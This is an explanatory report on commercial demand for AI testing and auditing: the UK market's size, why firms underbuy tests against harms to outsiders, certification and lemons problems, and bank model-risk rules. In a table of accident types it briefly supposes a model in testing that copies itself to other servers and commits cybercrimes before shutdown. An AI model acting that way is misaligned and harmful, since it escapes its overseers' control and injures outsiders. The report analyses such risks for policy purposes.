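# Commercial demand for AI testing and auditing, and how far it serves AI safety

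## What AI testing and auditing are, and who buys them

AI testing and auditing are ways of gathering evidence about an artificial intelligence system, or the company that makes it, for people who must decide whether to trust it. The umbrella term is AI assurance, which is also the usual term in Britain. Companies buy it because a law requires it, because a customer or an insurer asks for it, because they fear a lawsuit, or because a public failure has damaged trust in them. Accountancy firms, inspection companies and start-ups sell it. AI safety researchers also want AI systems tested, but often to answer different questions, and it is unclear how many of those questions commercial buyers will pay to answer.

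Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, warns that people use auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and that the words risk losing their meaning. Sellers interviewed for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), by the UK regulators' forum DRCF, said that nobody agrees on which services count as AI assurance. An example helps define the terms. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a triage model, software that reads the notes nurses take when emergency patients arrive and ranks the patients by urgency.

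### Kinds of examination

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. The maker of the triage model might run it on several thousand old cases and count how often it sends a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue. Red-teaming is a type of evaluation in which the tester tries to make the model fail, perhaps by feeding it contradictory notes. Both produce measurements, and someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough.

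An audit systematically examines a system or a company against claims or standards and ends in a stated conclusion. Here the auditor might start from the maker's claim that the model is as accurate for patients over eighty as for younger ones. The auditor would then gather evidence, which could include evaluations, documents and interviews, and conclude whether the claim holds. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) distinguishes technical audits, which measure a system's inputs and outputs for accuracy or bias, from compliance audits, which check whether an organisation has completed certain procedures. The difference matters to the hospital because a maker could pass a compliance audit even if its model ranks patients badly.

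Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a named standard. The hospital might ask the maker for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. That certificate would cover the maker's management but wouldn't show how well the model handles chest pain. Inspection means examining the product itself where it is used, at a particular time. An inspector could walk into the emergency department and check that staff are running the version the testers evaluated, and that nurses can overrule it.

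Accreditation is a check on the organisations that provide these services. In Britain the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses whether a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial. Little accreditation exists yet for AI. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance were issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation.

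It also matters who does the testing. The maker can test its own model (first-party testing). The buyer can test it (second-party), for instance by running it silently beside the nurses for a month and comparing the rankings. An outside body that is neither the maker nor the buyer can also test it, which is what "third-party" testing means here. Groves and colleagues define the terms differently. They call an examiner second-party if it has a contract with the company under examination, and third-party only if it has no such contract. Much of what is sold as third-party testing would not meet their stricter definition. Lawyers and insurers use "third party" to mean a person harmed who is not a customer.

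The developer knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a good result. An outsider has less at stake but often can't get enough access to the system. Providers told the DRCF that access is hardest to get when the client bought the system from another developer, as the hospital did. Some providers second staff to the client's team, or make sure that the purchase contract with the developer guarantees access. If a hospital brings in an auditor only after signing the contract, the developer may have no duty to give the auditor access.

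### Buyers and sellers

Firms that deploy AI in their own business are the most obvious buyers. The most detailed account of them, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, places the specialist sellers' main customers in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where firms already test and document things routinely. AI developers both buy and supply assurance. Governments buy it as users of AI. Researchers at Imperial College London report that, in defence and security, the UK government hopes outside assurance will help it adopt AI and meet its legal obligations. Insurers have an interest because they need to know what they are covering. The trade body techUK, whose members include sellers, claims in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now also ask for assurance evidence as part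 of their checks before investing.

The sellers include large accountancy firms, for which AI is a natural extension of the assurance they already sell over payment systems and cyber security. Standards and inspection companies have moved in from product testing. The British Standards Institution, for example, offers a service that examines an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets. Other sellers are start-ups that do little else, and non-profit evaluators, which tend to concentrate on the most capable models. Brundage (2026), a paper on auditing the companies that build those models, reflects this range, with contributors from universities, research groups such as Epoch AI and SaferAI, an insurer (the AI Underwriting Company) and the product-testing firm UL Solutions.

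The DRCF found that larger audit providers were more likely to carry out a full technical audit with tailored recommendations, while smaller and less experienced ones often sold a more hands-off review of governance. Many providers also offer to help fix the weaknesses they find.

### Testing to learn and testing to show

A company tests to learn when it buys a test to find faults and act on them. It tests to show when it buys a test to present the result to a regulator, customer, insurer or court. The test may be identical in both cases. Suppose the triage model's maker hires testers, and they discover that the model ranks elderly patients with sepsis too low. If the maker wanted to learn, it can use the finding to retrain the model. If it wanted a document for the hospital's purchasing committee, the finding is awkward to present, and next year the maker may prefer a less demanding tester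 or a narrower set of cases.

Testing an AI system to show others how it performs has a legitimate use. A hospital, for example, cannot see inside a model, so it needs a test result it can rely on. The same test can also help its buyer learn about the system. But the two aims can conflict, because a buyer who mainly wants to show a result has little reason to pay for a harder test than its audience demands.

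The sparse evidence on motives suggests that customers buy assurance more to reassure others than to find faults. Many providers told the DRCF that reputation was the first reason their customers came to them, though they saw foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act becoming more important. DSIT likewise concluded that most users seek assurance to reduce reputational risk. Customers concerned about reputation may still want to find faults, since finding them before the public does is one way to protect it. But sellers do promote assurance as a way to reassure others. PwC's *Non-financial assurance*, which covers much more than AI, presents outside scrutiny as a way to show regulators that a firm takes its obligations seriously, and so to avoid the cost and disruption of an investigation.

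Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports, from conversations with assurers, that monitoring after deployment is the service clients request least. This may be more telling than what they do buy. A hospital that wanted to learn how its triage model performs would keep monitoring it after it went live, because patients and staff habits change.

### Safety goals, and money from outside the market

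"Safety goals" here means preventing severe harm from AI, including harm to people outside any contract, and producing the knowledge needed to do so. The hospital's accuracy test partly serves these goals, since a badly ranked patient can die. But suppose the triage model runs on top of a general-purpose language model that could also help somebody make a biological weapon. The possible victims have no contract with the hospital or the maker, and the hospital has no particular reason to pay anyone to look for that ability. Pratt thinks outside assurance is perhaps most critical for such risks. The goals also include producing knowledge, and even a good test adds little to general knowledge if only the client reads the report.

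Governments and charitable donors also pay for AI testing. Some governments run their own testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which studies the security risks of advanced AI. The UK government also subsidises new methods. It announced an £11 million fund for novel kinds of assurance, with applications due to open in spring 2026, and had earlier spent over £500,000 on four teams developing ways to audit AI systems for bias. It says it does this because market incentives to invest in such innovation are weak. In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation set up a pilot that pairs testers with organisations deploying generative AI. Charitable donors mostly fund testing through non-profit evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues for separate funding because an examiner that depends on a company's money may become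 less critical. The market figures below leave out most of this non-commercial funding.

### The size of the UK market

Britain has tried harder than most countries to measure this market. DSIT commissioned a study from the consultancy Frontier Economics. The procurement register Contracts Finder (2023) lists a Frontier contract, apparently for this study, that ran from late November 2023 to March 2024, so the published figures describe the market at about that time.

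DSIT estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services in the UK, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus what they spend on bought-in goods and services, so it is smaller than revenue. But *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes this figure as revenue.

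Only 84 of the 524 firms are specialised assurance companies, and they contribute £0.36 billion. The largest group, 225 firms, consists of AI developers. Another 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are adopters of AI that do the work in-house. The services include advice and training as well as technical tests, and the count excludes non-profits and universities because they do not sell commercially. Independent examination of other organisations' AI systems therefore accounts for an unknown share of the £1.01 billion, probably less than half. The UK government acknowledges that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. Its roadmap also mentions "161 UK-based assurance firms" a few paragraphs after the figure of 524, without explaining the difference.

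Projections for 2035 differ by a factor of almost three. The lower one is £6.53 billion. In Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* the method is plain: take the growth rate of the last five years and extend it, assuming that many of the present barriers stay where they are. From £1.01 billion in 2024 that works out at roughly 18% a year. (The ministerial foreword to the DSIT document muddies this by saying that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken".)

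Ten months later the UK government put the market's potential at over £18.8 billion of value added, provided that barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. Reaching that figure needs growth of about 30% a year, and the roadmap does not show how the estimate was calculated. The condition about adoption explains most of the gap between the two estimates. Demand for assurance grows with the use of AI, so the higher figure is essentially a forecast of how fast Britain adopts AI, and is best read as a ceiling. In a statement to Parliament, the minister put the market at "as much as" £18.8 billion (Parallel Parliament, 2025), whereas the roadmap has "over".

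The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the value added of the whole British AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024. Under the higher projection, AI testing and auditing alone would be larger in 2035 than that whole sector was in 2024. This is less implausible than it sounds, because the sector's value added had doubled in a single year, but the projection still assumes a lot.

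Other forecasts vary just as widely. Greenberg, in *AI Assurance Tech Could Bring £18M to UK By 2030* (the headline should say billion), reports a think-tank estimate that a broader category, which includes security and authentication technology, could be worth over £18 billion a year by 2030. Global forecasts call for even more caution, especially those from firms that sell assurance or market research, since these firms gain from a large number. A forecaster can multiply the total by counting consultancy, software and in-house work as assurance.

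### Why demand falls short

In 2021 the UK government put "generating demand for assurance" first among six priorities for the field. Demand was still a concern in March 2026, when the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*. The study concludes that demand for independent assurance does not reflect its value. According to the study, regulation, liability or market expectations drive demand, but none of these yet does so strongly enough.

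Pratt, writing for the organisation, gives four reasons:

- Regulators have not made clear what they expect.
- Firms know little about what independent assurance can offer them.
- They worry about exposing proprietary systems to outsiders.
- They have a limited grasp of the risks of newer systems.

Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, adds a fifth from the same study, that developers already employ their own testers. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and took part in the workshop behind the study, so he has a stake in the diagnosis.

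Much of the testimony that demand is low comes from people with a professional interest in assurance, who stand to gain if demand rises. At a workshop in Glasgow that the Partnership on AI co-hosted, for example, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Asked what would raise it, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose transparency measures such as incident reporting. Evidence from potential buyers is stronger. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for DSIT, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK rules, and a poor understanding of assurance was among the main obstacles. The same research puts the gap between current turnover and possible demand at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, a range too wide to establish much more than that possible demand is larger.

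Some of the reluctance may be sensible. DSIT says that the quality of the tools and services on sale is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum review in which about 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics. A hospital may reasonably decline to pay for a test if it doesn't know how good the test is. The Partnership on AI expects demand to rise as the quality of assurers improves.

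Better information, clearer rules and more trustworthy examiners could remove most of the barriers on the Partnership's list. Frontier Economics names a further barrier that these changes would not remove, which is positive externalities. These are benefits of a test that go to people who did not pay for it. Even a perfectly informed firm with a perfectly reliable auditor would not count those benefits when deciding whether to buy a test.

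## Why a firm pays for testing, and which harms it has little reason to test for

A firm has a financial reason to buy a test when the fall in its own expected loss exceeds the test's price. Expected loss is the chance of a harm multiplied by what the harm would cost. Society gains from the test when the fall in everyone's expected loss exceeds the price. If a test costs c and cuts the chance of a harm from p₀ to p₁, the firm buys when

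(p₀ − p₁) × (the firm's loss) > c

and the test is worth having when

(p₀ − p₁) × (everyone's loss) > c.

The positive externality is the difference between the two left-hand sides. A test prevents harm only if the firm fixes the problems the test finds, so p₁ applies after those fixes, and c includes their cost.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a harm from 2% to 1%. The harm would cost $300 million, all of it borne by the firm, because its customers would demand refunds and go elsewhere. The test therefore lowers the firm's expected loss from $6 million to $3 million. That $3 million reduction is more than the test costs, so the firm buys it.

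Now suppose the harm is $5 billion and falls on people who have no dealings with the firm. The firm has $1 billion in assets, and there is a 15% chance that a court would hold it liable. It can't lose more than it has, so the test is worth 1% × 15% × $1 billion, or $1.5 million, to the firm. The firm does not buy the test, though it would have been worth $50 million to society.

| Case | Firm's gain | Society's gain | Does the firm buy? |
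|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million harm, borne by the firm through its customers | $3 million | $3 million | Yes |
| $5 billion harm to outsiders, $1 billion in assets, 15% chance of liability | $1.5 million | $50 million | No |
| The same, but the firm could pay the full $5 billion | $7.5 million | $50 million | Yes |
| The same, with $1 billion in assets but certain liability | $10 million | $50 million | Yes |

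In this example, the firm would buy the test if it either had more assets to lose or was more likely to be held liable. But even then, it would value the test at no more than a fifth of what it is worth to society, and it would refuse a better test priced at $15 million.

Because the firm can lose at most $1 billion, its gain would still be $1.5 million if the harm were $50 billion instead of $5 billion. For the same reason, a precaution that shrank the harm from $5 billion to $2 billion without making it less likely would be worth nothing to the firm.

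These sums assume that the firm is neutral about risk. A firm that dislikes uncertainty would pay somewhat more. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) express the value of an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty equal to the variability of the return multiplied by the investor's aversion to risk. They argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' checks can do much to govern AI, though not alone. But the expected return in their formula is the firm's own, so it leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it. They also think that firms become less averse to risk while a technology is fashionable, which would shrink the penalty just when many are adopting AI.

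### Product and non-product accidents

The example contrasts harm to a firm's own customers (a product accident) with harm to other people (a non-product accident). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) combines this distinction with the size of the harm. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and he proposes compulsory insurance for AI developers. He therefore has an interest in finding that markets fall short, although he states that the company did not fund the research. His examples for frontier AI are below.

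| | Product accident | Non-product accident |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer follows a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces somebody else's copyrighted material |
| Catastrophic (rare, sudden and above $100 million) | A firm uses another company's AI coding agent, which introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

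Market forces do more to prevent the harms in the left-hand column because the customers who suffer them can refuse to buy. In the simplest economic models, customers know how dangerous a product is and pay less for it as the danger rises. If a chatbot's errors cost each customer $10 a year on average, customers will pay $10 a year less for it, and the maker profits from any fix that costs less than $10 a year per customer. Some economists conclude that the market can partly or wholly replace lawsuits over such harms. People harmed by a model that escapes during testing can't protect themselves by refusing to buy it, so their only protection is liability, regulation or the conscience of the people running the company.

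Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. Unreliable models deter banks and other cautious buyers, so a company that solved the problem would win a lot of business. He expects fierce competition to lead companies to fund this kind of safety work, which is hard to separate from making a better product.

The market can still lead firms to spend too little or too much on safety. Firms take too little care when customers can't see how safe a product is. When rival products are close substitutes, firms may spend more on safety than is efficient, because each spends partly to win customers from the others.

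*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a similar effect in a mathematical model of an AI supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee for access. The agencies then decide how much of their own money to spend on safety, and finally how much to sell. Both the provider and the agencies spend this money on collecting data for safety training, for instance through red-teaming. More data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns.

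Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole, but the provider may spend too little. Its work makes the chatbot safer for every agency, yet it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it can negotiate. The provider is well placed to do this work because, as Brundage and colleagues point out in their case for auditing frontier developers, an improvement to the underlying model carries over to the many applications that depend on it. Providers may therefore test too little even when everyone harmed is a customer of some firm.

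Tsoy's result is theoretical and covers only lower-impact errors, explicitly excluding catastrophes. It depends on the assumption that accidents fall predictably as training data grows. That is reasonable for rude or careless answers, but nobody has a comparable curve for an AI system copying itself to other servers.

### What widens the gap

The basic source of the gap is harm to outsiders, which need not be catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that lets people create intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, while the system's maker may still have a satisfied customer.

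The gap is larger when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to compensate its victims, as in the $5 billion example. Expecting a government rescue can have much the same effect. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including one on oil drilling, that find strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take less care.

In theory, however, the risk of bankruptcy also lowers the effective cost of precautions, because a bankrupt firm would have lost that money to the victims anyway. This discount is tiny for rare harms. In the example, the firm has a 0.15% chance of facing a ruinous judgment even after the test, which lowers the effective cost of the $2 million test by about $3,000.

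It is less clear how far judgment-proofness applies to frontier developers. Trout asks whether they could pay $20 billion, which he takes as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they clearly could. Several start-ups probably could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI. These finances are from mid-2025, which makes them a poor guide to the start-ups now. Trout concludes, to his surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion among the large developers. He had argued the opposite in earlier papers. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

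This seems right for harms of about that size. But insurers can cover at most $20 billion, and a sufficiently bad catastrophe could cost far more. Some harms are so large that no company could pay the damages, and those are the ones that safety researchers worry about most. The smaller firms that build products on top of frontier models would be unable to pay for much smaller harms.

The chance of liability in the example is only 15% because a victim must usually show that a particular company's system caused the harm, and may fail to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Trout thinks that under present law developers are unlikely to be liable for many harms that arise when several AI systems interact, because nobody could say which system was responsible. In the example,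 the test would be worth its price only if the firm faced at least a 20% chance of liability. If the firm's lawyers put the chance at 5%, the test would be worth only $500,000.

Firms also have less reason to develop new tests, such as one for whether a model can help with a cyberattack, because rivals can copy the method once it is known. Suppose such a test costs $10 million to develop, and five AI developers would each gain $3 million from using it. None of them will pay for it alone, although together they would gain $15 million. Competition makes this worse if it leaves each firm with a smaller share of sales over which to spread the fixed cost. Trout accepts that companies refine established safety methods, such as training on human feedback, because this improves their products. He expects them to neglect exploratory research, where the costs come first and much of the benefit goes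 to others.

Races for market share make testing more expensive, because a delayed release can lose sales. In the first case above, testing left the firm $1 million ahead, so it would skip the test if the delay cost it more than $1 million in sales. A company releasing a major model might lose that much from less than a day's delay. Races also affect a company's own safety teams. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on these teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.

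Start-ups may have the least incentive to take care, because one that is losing money is more likely to fail from slow growth than from a lawsuit. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout applies to AI companies, firms in that position take even less care than their limited assets alone would lead them to take.

Trout's evidence that the race harms safety in practice is suggestive at best. He points to reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, fewer respondents said "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially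 neglected, but the respondents may simply have cared less about bias. The survey also asked for opinions about priorities and did not measure what companies spend.

Overconfidence can stop a firm from buying a test that would pay for itself. Suppose the firm facing the $300 million harm believes that its chance is 0.5%, when it is really 2%, and that the test would halve that chance. The test appears to be worth only $750,000, so the firm won't pay $2 million for it. Firms can learn from experience to correct this mistake for frequent harms, but not for rare ones. Trout adds that competition may favor overconfident firms, because the company willing to build the most powerful system fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

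Trout doesn't measure any of these distortions, so his judgement that the race and the shortage of research matter more than judgment-proofness rests on argument. Which distortion matters most affects the choice of remedy, because making a company hold more assets would help against judgment-proofness but wouldn't lead to a test method that no single company has reason to develop.

### Certificates and the market for lemons

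So far we have assumed that the firm knows roughly what it is selling. Customers often do not, which weakens the market pressure on firms to prevent even product accidents. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, where a bad car is called a lemon.

The triage model from the previous section can stand in for the car. Suppose half the models on offer are good and worth $1 million to a hospital, and half are poor and worth $400,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $700,000. If a good model costs $800,000 to supply, its maker leaves the market. Hospitals realise that only poor models remain, and the price falls to $400,000. No good models are sold, even though a hospital that could identify one would have paid up to $1 million for it.

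Brundage and colleagues fear something similar among frontier developers, because careful companies bear higher costs while careless ones can make the same claims at little expense. The experimental evidence is more mixed. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants worked through ten rounds of tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. With no information about quality, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare. When lemons were common, they used it too much, which is not what Akerlof's argument would suggest.

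Participants avoided more of the bad systems when they saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data. The improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when bad systems dominated. Even with full information, participants who could identify systems that were right 90% of the time delegated only about 58% of decisions, and lost around 20% compared with delegating them all. The experimenters fixed the share of bad systems, so the study is evidence about how buyers behave, but it cannot show whether good sellers would leave the market.

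A certificate can restore the market for triage models, but only if it is harder for makers of poor models to get. A certified model sells for $1 million and an uncertified one for $400,000, so the certificate is worth $600,000. Suppose the maker of a good model can pass the test for $100,000, while the maker of a poor one would first have to spend $700,000 on improvements. Only the maker of the good model applies, so hospitals can trust the certificate. If the test is so easy that either maker can pass it for $100,000, both apply, hospitals learn nothing from the certificate, and the price returns to $700,000. The maker of the good model can't cover its costs and leaves the market again, so only poor models remain on sale, all of them certified.

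*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI agents, states the condition more generally. If the net gain from certification rises steadily with an agent's quality, agents above a certain quality get certified and the rest don't. The paper adds that this sorting is useful only if the standard reflects real risk, since a standard that is merely expensive keeps out small competitors. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) reaches a similar condition for AI agents that advertise their abilities to one another. Honest agents can stand out once keeping up a false claim costs more than it gains. Nobody has built the proposed system, so it is still unknown how high that cost would have to be in a real network.

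By the same arithmetic, a seller who wants only the certificate prefers the easiest test that buyers accept. If hospitals treat two certificates alike, both are worth $600,000, and the seller does better to buy the one that costs less and is more likely to be granted. This is true whether the seller's model is good or poor, and it is why sellers shop for lenient auditors.

Sellers as a group may gain from inaccurate tests. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) models two sellers who can each have their product tested and then choose whether to disclose the result. If both products are equally good and the test is accurate, buyers see two identical products and competition drives profits to zero. A test with random errors will sometimes pass one and fail the other, and the seller that passes can then charge more. A firm with a good product may therefore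 not want an accurate test, though the model is stylised and AI products differ in many ways besides their test scores.

An uninformative certificate can do harm if buyers believe it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and claimed to verify them, but often carried out no checks. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that a safety mark that no longer reflects safety is worse than no mark, because it shifts risk to the buyers least able to see it. That argument is theoretical and concerns the European Union's mark for the security of digital products, but the mechanism is plausible, since a hospital buying a certified product may skip checks it would otherwise have made.

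Certification has worked elsewhere. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that prominently displayed hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Published report cards for healthcare providers also changed behaviour, but partly by encouraging providers to choose which patients to treat. Most of the evidence concerns products much easier to check than an AI system.

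Even a perfectly accurate certificate raises a product's price only if it covers something the buyer will pay for. The hospital will pay for a check of the triage model's accuracy, but probably not for a check of the biological-weapons risk of the language model underneath. Lemons theory explains why buyers fail to get the safety they want, but it doesn't address the safety of people who are not buyers.

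### Harm that strikes customers and outsiders together

Many harms fall partly on both sides of the matrix. Trout's coding agent example counts as a product accident because the firm that used the agent is a customer. But if a core platform shuts down, most of the people harmed have never dealt with the agent's maker.

Suppose the shutdown costs $5 billion in total. The maker would lose $300 million of that in refunds and lost customers, and expects to pay outsiders nothing. The $2 million test that cuts the chance of a shutdown from 2% to 1% is still worth $3 million to the maker, so the maker buys it, and society's expected loss falls by $50 million. Outsiders get this protection free because the bug that hurts them also hurts a customer. The customer's share of the harm can be small, since the test pays for itself once the maker stands to lose $200 million, or 4% of the total.

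A second test, also priced at $2 million, would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. That would be worth $25 million to society but only $1.5 million to the maker, so the maker does not buy the test. Commercial demand therefore pays for the first round of testing against a shared harm, but not for later rounds that would be worth much more to society than they cost.

Even the first round depends on the maker expecting customers to react. That expectation is fairly realistic for consumer chatbots because, as Trout notes, reviewers and public benchmarks expose everyday errors. A business that lets a coding agent act on its systems finds it harder to foresee what could go wrong. If it can't tell a careful maker from a careless one, the careful maker has less to gain from the test, and the lemons problem returns.

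A feature that helps the customer can harm outsiders. Brighter headlights help the person who buys the car but can dazzle oncoming drivers. A test designed for buyers would measure how far the driver can see, and might reward glare. American car insurers fund a research institute that rates headlights, and one study that Trout cites found that its ratings correlate with crash rates at night. Insurers have a reason to care about glare because they also cover the oncoming drivers. Trout calls such cooperation between insurers the exception. AI systems pose similar conflicts. A coding agent that refuses to look for security holes in other people's software protects outsiders, but a customer with a legitimate reason to ask may count the refusal as a fault.

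## Testing required in banking, medicine, hiring and EU product law

A law that requires a test changes the sum a firm does before paying for one. The firm still counts the fall in its own expected loss, but it also counts the penalty it avoids by having the test. Call the fine F, and let q be the chance that a regulator catches a firm without an acceptable test. The firm buys when

(p₀ − p₁) × (the firm's loss) + q × F > c.

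In the earlier example of a $5 billion harm to outsiders, the firm did not buy a test that cost $2 million because it was worth only $1.5 million to the firm. A $10 million fine for skipping the test, with a 20% chance of detection, raises that value by $2 million to $3.5 million, so the firm buys the test. A legal duty can therefore create demand for tests against harms that customers would not pay to prevent.

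Whether required testing reduces risk depends on what the regulator accepts as a test. Suppose it also accepts a $50,000 audit that finds and prevents nothing. The good test costs $2 million and avoids $1.5 million in harm and $2 million in fines, which leaves the firm $1.5 million better off. The empty audit avoids only the fines but leaves the firm $1.95 million better off, so the firm buys it and the risk is not reduced.

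Testing rules in banking, medicine, hiring and EU product law differ in who must have a system tested, what the tests cover, who does the testing, who sees the results and what happens when a system does badly.

### Banks and the models they use

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, covered the statistical models that help banks price loans, flag fraud and estimate losses. The regulators asked banks to have each model checked by people who had not built it.

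Guidance isn't law, but it created a lot of work for banks because examiners visit regularly and can criticise what they find. Orrick, a law firm that advises banks, says in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the guidance drove substantial investment in regular checks, documentation and the staff structures around them.

The check, or validation, has three parts. The validator first examines the model's design, including its data and assumptions (conceptual soundness). The validator also compares the model's predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis). If the model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default within a year and 5% did, the bank has been charging too little for its loans and should adjust the model. Finally, the bank keeps watching for changes in the borrowers or the economy that could make the model unreliable (ongoing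 monitoring).

Banks validate their models mostly to learn whether they work, because the bank itself loses money when a model underestimates defaults. The test also has a clear metric, since borrowers either repay or don't. Validation is weaker at finding harm to people outside the bank. If a model rejects creditworthy applicants, the bank has no repayment data that would reveal the mistake.

Banks spend much of their testing money on their own staff, so outside auditors earn less from it than the total suggests. Management and examiners see the results, but the public generally does not. A bank that finds a fault can adjust the model, restrict its use or build a new one.

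The agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation but is less demanding. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from the old threshold of $1 billion. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. These changes reduce q × F in the formula.

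The new guidance also puts less weight on independence. The agencies still want critics independent enough to be objective, but they consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation. Orrick contrasts this with the old guidance, which covered reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers in detail. The agencies have a point, since a careful colleague may find more than an independent reviewer who only checks that the forms are complete. But a validator whose manager wants to launch the model faces the same pressure that Brundage and colleagues describe among safety teams at frontier developers.

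Supervisors had already begun to relax their demands by 2025, when the OCC told small banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks may well keep most of their validation, because bad models cost them money. They are most likely to drop the work they did only to satisfy examiners. Some of that was probably paperwork, and some may have been testing that protects people other than the bank.

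#### Generative AI in banks

The revised guidance leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. It says banks should use their wider risk management to decide which controls these systems need.

The older method does not suit a customer-service chatbot well. The developer may not hand over the code or training data, so the bank may be unable to examine the design in detail. The bank can eventually check a model's prediction about a loan against whether the borrower repaid, but there may be no similar outcome for checking a paragraph of text. The chatbot may also answer the same question differently on different days, and its developer can change the underlying model after the bank has tested it.

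Examiners have been asking about these systems anyway. In June 2026 CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that supervisors were asking banks about vendors, customer data and "kill switches", and one source said AI came up in every bank examination. By October the questions had become more specific. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) describes supervisors asking how banks limit their AI agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but they suggest that a bank needs some evidence about its AI systems even without a specific rule.

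In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a written framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the federal government's current term for AI in general. The framework has 16 components and bases the strength of controls mainly on the consequences of a system's actions and its freedom to act. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can start customer transactions, which may be riskier than a more sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Under the framework, a single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose vendors keep changing them.

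However, the framework imposes no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists many things that a bank "may" do. Banks can also adapt how often they test an AI system and how independent the testers are.

The framework could still affect what banks buy. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that banks respond to it by adding AI-specific terms to their vendor contracts, including audit rights and a duty to report incidents. Audit rights would help outside testers get access to systems that banks buy from vendors.

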